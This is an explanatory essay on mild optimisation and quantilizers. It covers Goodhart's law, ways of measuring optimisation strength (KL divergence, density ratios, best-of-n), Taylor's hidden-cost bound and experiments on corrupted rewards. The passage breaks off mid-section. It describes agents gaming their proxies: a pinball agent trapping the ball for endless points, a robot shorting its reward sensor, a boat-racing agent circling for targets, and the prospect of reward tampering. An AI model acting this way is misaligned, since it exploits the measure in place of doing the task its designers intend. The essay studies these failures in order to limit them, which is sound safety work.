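# How weak is weak enough: calibrating an optimiser's strength against usefulness

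## The problem and the units of optimisation strength

Mild optimisation is an approach to designing artificial agents that look for actions that score well on some measure of success, but stop short of the best-scoring action they could find. Designers limit the search because the measure never exactly matches what they want, and a hard enough search tends to end at the actions where the mismatch is largest. They have to decide how much to limit it, because an agent that searches too hard may do serious harm and one that barely searches may be no use.

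The *true objective* is what the designers want. They can neither write it down nor measure it in full, so they give the agent a *proxy*, a score that they can compute. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a typical case. The company would like a language model's answers to be helpful, but judging helpfulness takes careful human checking, so it trains a second model to predict human preferences and optimises the answers to score well on those predictions. The *base distribution* is the spread of actions the agent would take with no optimisation. It might be the range of things a person would do in the agent's place, or the answers a language model gives before anyone tunes it. *Optimisation strength* is how far selecting actions by the proxy moves them away from the base distribution.

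### Why selection favours the proxy's errors

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height is the proxy, skill at basketball is the true objective, and the people who turn up for the trial are the base distribution. Choosing from the taller half of them will probably improve the team, but choosing the single tallest person in a large country is a worse idea. That person's extra height may well come from something unconnected with basketball, perhaps a growth disorder that damages the joints.

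This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the simplest version of the law, in which the proxy equals the true objective plus random noise. A high score usually comes partly from a high true value and partly from upward error. If true value and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an action that scores 4 above average has an expected true value only 2 above average. The damage is slight, since the action with the highest score is still the best bet. They call this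 effect the regressional form of the law, and it occurs with every inexact proxy.

The problem is worse when some scores are noisier than others. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, and the agent's estimates of them have a typical error of 2 dollars. The other five lose 20 dollars each, and their estimates have a typical error of 100 dollars. Every estimate is right on average. Yet an agent that takes the highest estimate will pick a losing action about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one of the noisy ones, and it will lose about 17 dollars on average. Choosing at random among all ten would lose an average of 5 dollars, and choosing at random among the five highest estimates would lose about 1.50. The *turning point* is the strength beyond which more selection lowers the true objective, and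 in this example it lies somewhere short of full maximisation. Yudkowsky adds that the problem grows as the search widens, and that it also affects agents that don't list their options one by one, because a search that climbs step by step towards higher scores will follow the upward errors too.

Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an extremal form, in which strong selection carries the agent into a region where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. As *Embedded Agency* points out, weak optimisation may give no sign of such a breakdown, which makes it hard to foresee. Taylor et al. (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a common way to get there: when an objective depends on only some of the variables in play, an optimiser will often push the rest to extreme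 values. If people care about one of those neglected variables, the outcome is a *hidden cost*, a harm that the action does and the proxy does not count. (The remaining forms in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, causal and adversarial, need someone to intervene in the system or game the score. The regressional and extremal forms need only selection.)

### Mild optimisation and the quantilizer

Yudkowsky responded with the idea of mild optimisation. Arbital, a wiki that carried much of his writing on AI, illustrates it with the task of painting one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, rather than going on to fill the universe with pink cars for a slightly better score.

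Capping the score does not make an agent mild. Suppose the agent earns 1 point if at least one car is pink and nothing otherwise. It can still raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 by painting a few extra cars, and a maximiser would keep painting until it ran out of paint. Telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success permits a modest plan, but it also permits an extreme one with a 0.99999999 chance. Yudkowsky wanted a design whose mildness could be adjusted and would stay where it was set.

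Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one candidate, the *q-quantilizer*, in 2015. It ranks the actions in the base distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Actions inside the top fraction keep their relative odds, each with its base probability divided by q. Actions below it get no probability, and an action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 the quantilizer behaves exactly like the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser.

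MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer over human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The proxy can steer it to good strategies that a person would rarely think of, while the base distribution keeps it away from bizarre ones. If people asked to cure cancer would almost never try to reduce cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal illness, a quantilizer is unlikely to try it either, even if the proxy scores that plan highly. Raising q makes the quantilizer safer, and Taylor proved that its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. But raising q also reduces the proxy's influence, and so the chance that the quantilizer will do something a person could not.

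A quantilizer is simple enough to implement for moderate q. With q = 0.01, it can draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all, and pick at random among the best 100. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which is fair for very small q.

### The dials, and a common unit

The quantile is one of several ways to set optimisation strength. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses it as a general gauge of optimisation pressure, where a smaller surviving fraction means more pressure. Language-model developers more often use *best-of-n*, which draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softened version, which favours high scores among the n samples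 without always taking the top one. Developers can also train the model to score higher, with either a penalty for moving away from the base distribution or a budget that limits how far it can move. For agents that plan ahead, search depth also sets optimisation strength, but there is no fixed conversion between it and the other measures.

Comparing these dials takes a common unit. The *density ratio* of an action is its probability under the optimiser divided by its probability under the base distribution. A ratio of 5 means the optimiser is five times as likely to take that action. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of this ratio over the actions the optimiser takes. Writing P for the optimiser's distribution and B for the base distribution:

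KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) · ln [ P(a) / B(a) ]

With natural logarithms the answer comes out in nats, and with logarithms to base 2 in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

For a quantilizer, every action in the top fraction q has a ratio of 1/q, so the average logarithm is ln(1/q). At q = 0.01 that is ln 100, or 4.61 nats (6.64 bits).

For best-of-n, let u be an action's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The chance that all n samples rank below u is uⁿ, so the density ratio at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which reaches its maximum of n at the top rank. Averaging the ratio's logarithm gives ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or 3.62 nats (5.2 bits). Best-of-100 therefore has the same maximum density ratio as the 0.01-quantilizer but moves about one nat less from the base distribution on average. The difference arises because 37% of the time none of the hundred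 samples lies in the top 1%.

| Setting | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| best-of-10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 10 |
| q = 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 | 100 |
| best-of-100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 100 |
| q = 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 | 1,000 |
| best-of-1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 1,000 |

These figures are for a single decision. Over several independent decisions the nats add up and the ratios multiply.

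They also assume a base distribution with many possible actions, none of them very likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual best-of-n formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However many samples one draws, selection can at most double the good answer's probability, from one half to one, so the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The same limit applies to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 nats for best-of-100.

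KL and the density ratio can give very different measures of an optimiser's strength. Suppose a system follows the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise takes one particular action that the base distribution would take once in a trillion decisions. Its KL is about 0.22 nats, hardly more than best-of-2, but it makes that action ten billion times more likely. A ceiling on the density ratio rules out this behaviour, which a ceiling on KL would allow. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) covers both measures with the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order. At order 1 the Rényi divergence is KL, and as the order grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The paper's bound for best-of-n rises with the order, from ln n − (n − 1)/n at order 1 to ln n in the limit.

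The conversion between best-of-n and quantilizers therefore depends on the measure. Best-of-100 has the same KL as a quantilizer with q of about 0.027, which makes no action more than 37 times likelier. Matching the KL of the 0.01-quantilizer requires best-of-271, which makes some actions 271 times likelier.

The KL penalty is harder to convert. Training maximises the expected score minus β times the KL, so β sets how heavily moving away from the base distribution is penalised. As Beirami and colleagues note, the solution multiplies each action's base probability by e raised to the power score/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β means strong optimisation, but the strength also depends on how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the KL is σ²/(2β²). Setting β equal to σ gives half a nat, and setting it to a third of σ gives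 4.5 nats, close to the 0.01-quantilizer. Unlike the quantilizer, this optimiser has no ceiling on its density ratio, which grows exponentially with the score.

A KL budget at least specifies the optimiser's strength directly. The usual comparison with best-of-n sets n = e^Δ for a budget of Δ nats, so a budget of 4.61 nats is compared with best-of-100, which uses 3.62 nats. Because the KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, large budgets are impractical to reach by sampling. OpenAI estimates that 10 nats would require an n of around 60,000, and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to go that far. The company also warns that "not all nats are equal". At small budgets, best-of-n gains more per nat than reinforcement learning does, so two systems with the same KL need not have gained equally.

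### Strength as a number of bits

In November 2021 a LessWrong user, itaibn0, argued that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect optimiser limited to strategies with very short descriptions. An agent that picks the best strategy it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits, plus a constant number of extra bits, does as well as a q-quantilizer. For q = 0.01, log₂(1/q) is 6.64 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of a hundred.

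The argument takes the base distribution to be random strategies, written as something like computer programs, and runs in both directions. If a strategy takes k bits to describe, random choice will find it or an equivalent about once in 2ᵏ tries. The strategy and its equivalents therefore make up about 2⁻ᵏ of the base distribution, and a quantilizer that keeps only the top 2⁻ᵏ must do at least as well. In the other direction, suppose a fixed pseudo-random procedure generates a long list of strategies. One from the top 2⁻ᵏ will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ᵏ entries, so the short-message optimiser can specify it by its position on the list, which takes about k bits.

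From this itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers were a failure, since MIRI's researchers had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and had not been satisfied. The equivalence seems sound, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion, because the harm a few bits can do depends on the options available. The equivalence also covers only outputs. A system that searches without limit internally and then emits two bits might find some other way to affect the world, which is less likely for a system that merely samples and ranks.

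A reply on the forum illustrated the point about the base distribution with a robot that makes coffee. Suppose people steer the robot by joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that picks from the top quarter of their attempts, which takes 2 bits of selection, will make coffee reliably, provided the proxy scores attempts that produce coffee above those that don't. If the base distribution is instead random motor commands, nearly all attempts leave the robot twitching on the floor. If one sequence in 10³⁰ produces coffee, finding it takes about 100 bits. A limit of 6.64 bits is therefore ample for the first base distribution but far too low for the second.

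Safety also depends on how often people in the agent's position would take a ruinous action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 caps the density ratio at 100, so it can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is for those people. If they would take the ruinous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in ten thousand. If they would take it once in fifty, the cap gives no protection, and the quantilizer might take it every time.

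## The limit that tolerable harm sets on strength

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any action can become, which also limits the harm it can do. Designers who know how much harm they can accept can therefore work out the smallest q, and so the greatest strength, they can use. This calculation assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so an action may turn out worse than the proxy indicates but not better. It also assumes that the average hidden cost of the base distribution is at most some known number, k.

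### Taylor's guarantee

Write B(a) for an action's probability under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for its hidden cost. Since Q(a) is never more than B(a)/q,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ [B(a)/q]·c(a) = k/q

That completes the proof, which holds however the harm is distributed among the plans. Suppose the base distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans with an average hidden harm of 0.005, for a total of 5. If all of that harm comes from the plan with the highest proxy score, a maximiser causes a harm of 5. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random among the 100 plans with the highest proxy scores, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the harmful one and causes an average harm of 0.05, ten times the base average. The average is the same if the harm is spread evenly over those 100 plans, because each then causes 0.05. The quantilizer does better than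 its guarantee only if some of the harm comes from plans below its cutoff.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case. Suppose an agent takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. An opponent could assign all the hidden cost to that action while keeping the average cost under the base distribution at k, and the agent's expected cost would exceed k/q. So an agent that must stay within k/q however the costs are assigned must keep every action within that 1/q limit. Among the agents that do, the one with the highest expected proxy score gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows and gives the rest none, as a quantilizer does. A forum discussion, *explained simply quantilizers*, treats this theorem as the important part of Taylor's work because language-model training already uses a KL penalty to keep systems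 close to a base distribution.

The guarantee fails completely for an agent that can take actions that have zero probability under the base distribution, because the harm from those actions doesn't count towards k. This can easily happen by accident when there is a continuum of possible actions, since each single action then has a base probability of zero. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour will usually settle on one action, and the hidden harm from that action then has no limit.

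### The best q for a known k

A quantilizer's guaranteed value is its expected proxy score minus the largest hidden cost it could incur:

G(q) = m(q) − k/q

Here m(q) is the average proxy score of the top fraction q, and k has to be in the same units as the proxy. Lowering q raises both terms. To find the best setting, start with only the highest-scoring actions and let in lower-scoring ones a few at a time. The guarantee behaves like an average with a fixed charge of k shared among the actions kept, and a new member raises an average only if it scores above it. The best q is therefore the one at which the score at the cut, v(q), equals the guarantee itself:

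v(q) = m(q) − k/q

If proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the score at the cut is 1 − q and the average score above it is 1 − q/2. The condition becomes q²/2 = k, so q = √(2k). With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.90. Imitation, or following the base distribution with no selection, guarantees 0.495.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
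|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.017 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| 0.03 | 0.985 | 0.167 | 0.818 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5.000 | −4.001 |

Setting q this way requires an estimate of k, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to get one. The formula does at least tolerate fairly large errors. If the designers estimate k ten times too low, they will choose a q of about 0.03 and still be guaranteed roughly 0.82. If their estimate is a hundred times too low, they will choose 0.01, and the guarantee falls to 0.495, no better than imitation. An estimate a hundred times too high gives the same guarantee, because they will choose q = 1. Even higher estimates still leave them with imitation, but an estimate ten thousand times too low leads to q = 0.001 and a possible loss of 4, on a scale where the best score is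 1. Someone who is very unsure of k should therefore lean towards a larger q.

How far k must fall to justify a smaller q also depends on the distribution of proxy scores. If the scores are uniform, k must fall a hundredfold to justify a q ten times smaller, because there is little left to gain near the top. If they follow a bell curve, there is more to gain there, and a fourteenfold fall in k, from 0.047 to 0.0034 standard deviations, is enough to justify moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01.

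The same sums show that, in the uniform example, designers lose little by using best-of-n, a widely used method that *explained simply quantilizers* describes as simpler and almost as good. Best-of-n can make an action up to n times likelier, so its worst expected harm is nk. The best choice in this example is n = 13, which gives an average score of 0.929 and a worst expected harm of 0.065, for a guarantee of 0.86.

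### When hidden effects can also be good

In many tasks the proxy misses benefits as well as harms. Carey (2019) analyses this case in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* In the paper's *robust reward problem*, an agent has a proxy and a set of human demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. An action's true value is its proxy score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. Carey calls the demonstrations *k-adequate* if their average hidden reward is at least −k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will mostly get them right when demonstrating the task. The goal is to find the strategy with the best worst case over every hidden reward that fits this condition, and the answer depends on what limits the hidden reward has.

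| Hidden reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilize | m(q) − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Maximise or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest proxy score − c, or average base score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitate | Average base score − k |

If hidden rewards have an upper limit of c, quantilizing is still best, and setting c to zero recovers Taylor's result. But the guarantee weakens quickly as c grows, because hidden benefits in the base distribution can offset hidden harms. The demonstrators might do a great deal of unrecorded good and nearly as much unrecorded damage, so that the average is close to zero, and a quantilizer might reproduce the damage without the good. In the uniform example with k = 0.005, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 cuts the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.90 to zero. The best q rises to 0.46, where the guarantee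 is only 0.64.

If harm is limited but benefit is not, quantilizing is never the best choice. A quantilizer with q below 1 never takes the worst-scoring actions. An opponent can give those actions large hidden benefits, which keeps the base average up, and assign the full harm c to every action the quantilizer might take. The quantilizer's loss is then c whatever q is, so taking the action with the highest proxy score would be at least as good. Imitation may still be better if k is small and c is large.

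If hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any departure from the base distribution is unsafe. An agent that departs from it takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. The opponent makes the first action enormously harmful and the second beneficial enough that the two cancel on average under the base distribution, but the agent does net harm.

Taylor recognised a version of this problem. According to MIRI, her paper shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Even a trip to the shops may have large effects years later, some good and some bad. These roughly cancel for ordinary people, but may not when an agent selects among such trips. The k/q limit is therefore most credible for contained tasks, where the proxy already captures most of the good an action can do and the main worry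 is harmful side effects.

### A rule for disasters

Often the designers care less about average cost than about the chance of one terrible outcome. Give a disaster a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and k becomes the base rate of disaster, d. A quantilizer then causes a disaster with probability at most d/q. To keep that within a tolerance t, the designers need

q ≥ d/t

If the base rate of harm, d, is one in a million and the tolerable rate, t, is one in ten thousand, q can be as low as 0.01. The ratio t/d, here 100, is how many times safer people are than they need to be, and it is also the largest density ratio the agent can have.

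Over N independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is at most N·d/q, so a tolerance that covers the whole series requires q ≥ N·d/t. In the same example, ten decisions raise the smallest safe q to 0.1. A hundred raise it to 1, which leaves no room for optimisation, and beyond that even the people would exceed the tolerance. Repetition doesn't change the q that maximises guaranteed value, because gains and harms grow together. It matters only when the tolerance stays fixed as the number of decisions grows. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day will quickly use up a fixed tolerance unless its base distribution is extremely safe. Taylor's targeted-impact quantilizing, which limits the agent's impact only in a chosen domain, is one attempt to recover some strength.

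The rule also assumes that each disaster comes from a single decision. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and one reason is that density ratios multiply. Suppose an agent places ten orders for chemicals that are each harmless alone but dangerous in one particular combination. If the agent applies q = 0.1 to each order separately, it can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as people to order that combination. If people would order it once in 10¹² series, the agent could order it once in a hundred.

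The remedy is to treat the whole series as one action and apply q = 0.1 to that. The combination then becomes at most ten times more likely. But the agent also selects far less strongly, since it now picks once from the best tenth of complete series instead of from the best tenth at each of ten steps. Designers who set q for each step have to decide whether the harms they fear come from single steps or from combinations, because the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, N, for single-step harms and exponentially for combinations.

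### Why a KL budget gives no such cap

A limit on KL divergence doesn't protect against rare disasters in this way, since 0.22 nats are enough to raise one from a probability of one in 10¹² to one in 100. A formula from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explains why so few are needed. Raising a single action from a base probability d to a much larger α, and otherwise following the base distribution, costs about

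α · ln(α/d)

The action's rarity affects the KL only through a logarithm, which is about 23 for a ten-billionfold increase in probability, and multiplying by an α of one in 100 reduces that to about 0.23. A quantilizer with the same KL has a q of 0.80 and could raise the disaster's probability from 1 in 10¹² to at most 1.25 in 10¹².

Other measures of distance fall in between. The *chi-squared divergence* is the variance of the density ratio across the base distribution, so a very large ratio counts heavily even when the action is rare. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a limit on this divergence as much more conservative than the KL limits common in reinforcement learning. We can compare the measures by setting each limit at the level that a 0.01-quantilizer uses and calculating how likely the one-in-10¹² disaster could become.

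| What the designers limit | Level for q = 0.01 | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1 in 100,000 |
| KL divergence | 4.61 nats | 18 in 100 |

Limiting *total variation distance*, the total amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, is even worse than limiting KL divergence. A budget of 0.01 lets an agent give a 1% chance to any action, including one that the base distribution would never take and that a KL limit would therefore rule out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the agent's expected reward become more likely, even if the base distribution is perfectly trustworthy.

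In practice the base distribution is usually a model trained to imitate people, and its rate of disaster, d, may be higher than theirs. The paper shows that for an ideal Bayesian imitator, one that weighs every simple explanation of the human data, any simple event that has never happened before gives a KL-limited agent an opening to follow a simple reward-maximising policy. This holds however much data the imitator has seen. A designer who applies the d/t rule with the human rate of disaster, but samples from an imitator, may therefore have much less protection than the rule suggests.

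A KL budget permits these outcomes but doesn't cause them. An agent has a reason to use the budget for the rare action only if the proxy scores that action very highly, which is much more likely when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail.

### Quantilizing in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that is easy to exploit. The base distribution came from human play. For each setting of q, Carey ranked the recorded games by the proxy, kept the top fraction and trained a neural network to imitate them. The description of the method gives q between 0.125 and 0.5, but the plotted results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Carey compared each quantilizer with a network that imitated all the games and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

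- In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment, so the maximiser stayed on the hill without finishing. Carey used 901 recorded games.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to stay up and travel forwards. The proxy was its average forward lean, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. There were 3,835 recorded games, which took about four hours to collect.
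- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score in the game. The true objective subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely and that the maximiser duly found. The 380 recorded games came from a public dataset.

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on the true objective in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than imitation, but the quantilizers with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's summary that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore true of the maximiser but not of imitation.

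These results don't fit the theory well. Of the three, only Video Pinball is covered by the theory's guarantee, because its hidden reward can never be positive, yet quantilizing gained nothing there. A smaller q didn't clearly raise even the proxy score in that game, which suggests that the networks weren't carrying out the selection properly. Carey notes that a real quantilizer has only samples from the base distribution and only approximates the ideal quantilizer. A shortage of data may have contributed, since the top 1% of the Pinball games is only about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper.

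Selection worked in Hopper for a different reason. Human games with more forward lean also tended to go better, so selecting by the proxy picked out better play. The guarantee limits the damage from selection, but selection helps only if the proxy and the true objective agree within the range of things people do.

### Corrupted rewards and a threshold that sets itself

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which the agent sees a false reward in some situations. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper measures performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the environment.

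No agent can do well without some assumption about the false rewards. Every environment has a mirror image in which the true rewards are reversed but the observed rewards are the same. An agent can't tell the two apart, so its worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

They then assumed that at most a fraction f of the states (the situations the agent can be in) show false rewards, and that good states are plentiful. In particular, if rewards run from 0 to 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. The chance that it picks a false one is at most f/(1 − δ), and otherwise it earns at least δ. Its true reward is therefore at least

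δ · [1 − f/(1 − δ)]

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are false, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. An ordinary reward maximiser can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. As with √(2k) in the uniform example, the best setting depends on the square root of how bad the proxy might be, so an error in f matters less than one might expect.

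It also matters whether the agent randomises over actions or states. If 99 of a hundred available actions lead to the same false state and the other leads to a good one, an agent that adds randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the false state. The quantilizing agent draws from states, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one. Likewise, a large set of high-scoring policies gives no protection if they all collect their reward from the same false source.

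Everitt and colleagues ran the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. The results are true reward averaged over 100 runs. The last row shows the calculated reward for picking at random, with equal probability, from the goal tiles and the false tile.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
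|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximiser) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning (favours high rewards, with randomness) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilizing agent did far better than the others in nearly every case, although its results varied a lot from run to run, depending on which tile it drew. The experiment is less useful for choosing δ, because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so admit exactly the same tiles. An ideal agent would earn the same with each. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to an even draw. With one goal tile, the agents with higher thresholds ended up mostly on the false tile. The rule does not explain this, and the cause is probably how the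 agent was built or trained. The theory would recommend δ = 0.8 for this grid, but its assumption that good states are plentiful requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, and the grid never had more than four.

In real tasks, how much score an agent must give up to avoid an exploit will depend on how far the exploit outscores honest play. Everitt and colleagues mention a well-known boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a lagoon hitting targets. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race, so they estimate that an agent could give up about 20% of its score and then choose among many winning routes. An agent that can tamper with its own reward signal might have to give up much more.

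They left open whether an agent could adapt its threshold without anyone setting it in advance. Nine years later, Russo partly answered this by analysing *success conditioning*, a common training method in which developers collect a system's attempts, keep the successful ones and train the system to imitate them. Russo proved that this is the same as seeking the largest improvement within a limit on chi-squared divergence, and that the data determine the limit. It equals the relative variance in success rates across the actions the system already tries, so the system moves far from its existing behaviour only if the choice of action makes a large difference to success.

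In Russo's example of the cautious extreme, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and each is tried equally often. One round of success conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. For a language model whose answers either pass or fail, success conditioning keeps only the passes, which multiplies the probability of each passing answer by one over the pass rate. A model that passes 5% of the time therefore becomes a quantilizer with q = 0.05 and a worst-case hidden cost of 20k.

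This method sets the optimiser's strength automatically, but it does so from how often the base distribution succeeds and ignores k, so it is poorly suited to limiting harm. On a harder task, with a pass rate of one in a thousand, the same method would allow hidden costs of up to 1,000k. Russo's proof that performance can't get worse also applies only to success as the developers measure it. When they replace pass or fail with a score threshold, Russo finds that the improvement may be larger but may also diverge from the true objective, and someone again has to choose the threshold.

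## How the tails of the proxy's error move the safe setting

Taylor's guarantee allows for the worst case, in which all the hidden harm lies among the highest-scoring actions. Whether harm is actually concentrated there depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough, designers can keep gaining by selecting harder. If they are more common, the top scores come mostly from error, and selecting harder past some point undoes the earlier gains.

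### What a very high score is evidence of

As in the simplest form of Goodhart's law, the score here is the true value plus an error. Suppose for now that the error doesn't depend on the true value, and that half the actions in the base distribution are worth 1 and half are worth 0. An action that scores 6 is then either worth 1 with an error of 5 or worth 0 with an error of 6. The odds that it is worth 1 equal the frequency of errors of 5 divided by the frequency of errors of 6.

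If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, errors of 5 are about 245 times as common as errors of 6, so the action is almost certainly good. If they follow an exponential curve, which falls by the same factor (here 2.7) with each unit of error, the odds that the action is good stay at 2.7 to 1 however high the score. A *heavy-tailed* distribution thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, errors of 5 are only 1.9 times as common as errors of 6, and errors of 99 are hardly more common than errors of 100.

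| Score | Chance the action is good: bell-curve error | Exponential error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-n when the true value has an upper and a lower limit. As n grows, the expected true value approaches its maximum under bell-curve error and levels off below the maximum under exponential error. Under heavy-tailed error it returns to the average of the base distribution, so if selection helps at all, the expected true value must peak at a finite n. In the heavy-tailed example above, the best n is 11, or about 1.5 nats.

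When the proxy's error follows a bell curve, drawing more samples is safe but improves the result slowly. If true values vary continuously, halving the remaining shortfall requires raising the number of samples, n, to roughly its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

Even a small amount of heavy-tailed error brings back the turning point. If one score in a million comes from a heavy-tailed source, best-of-n behaves normally while n is far below a million, but the expected true value eventually falls back to the base average as n grows. Designers may therefore be unable to tell in advance how heavy the tail is.

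### From correlation to a limit on q

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies the correlation between the proxy and the true objective among the actions that survive selection. This correlation falls to zero in the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, where further selection is useless, and turns negative in the *strong* form, where further selection does harm.

Exponential error produces the weak form, and error that follows a power law can produce the strong form. The difference is in how far surviving actions score above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is a score of 5 and the density of errors falls as the 3.5th power of their size. An action worth 0 needs an error of at least 5 to survive. If it survives, its error is on average two thirds larger than that minimum, so its mean score is 8.3. An action worth 1 needs an error of at least 4, and its mean score if it survives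 is 7.7, so the worse action scores higher on average. Under exponential error, both actions exceed the cutoff by the same amount on average, so the scores of survivors give no information about their value.

The paper turns this into a rough limit on selection. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If error and true value are independent, the correlation ρ between proxy and true objective satisfies

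ε² = 1/ρ² − 1

When the proxy's error follows a power law, the paper warns against keeping a top fraction smaller than ε. By that rule, a correlation of 0.9 means keeping at least the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule seems too strict. Its derivation assumes true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12, but the paper's formula for the size of the error uses 12 instead. With the correct variance and small errors, the turning point is at a top fraction of about ε/√12. The third column below gives the turning point for the 3.5th-power error.

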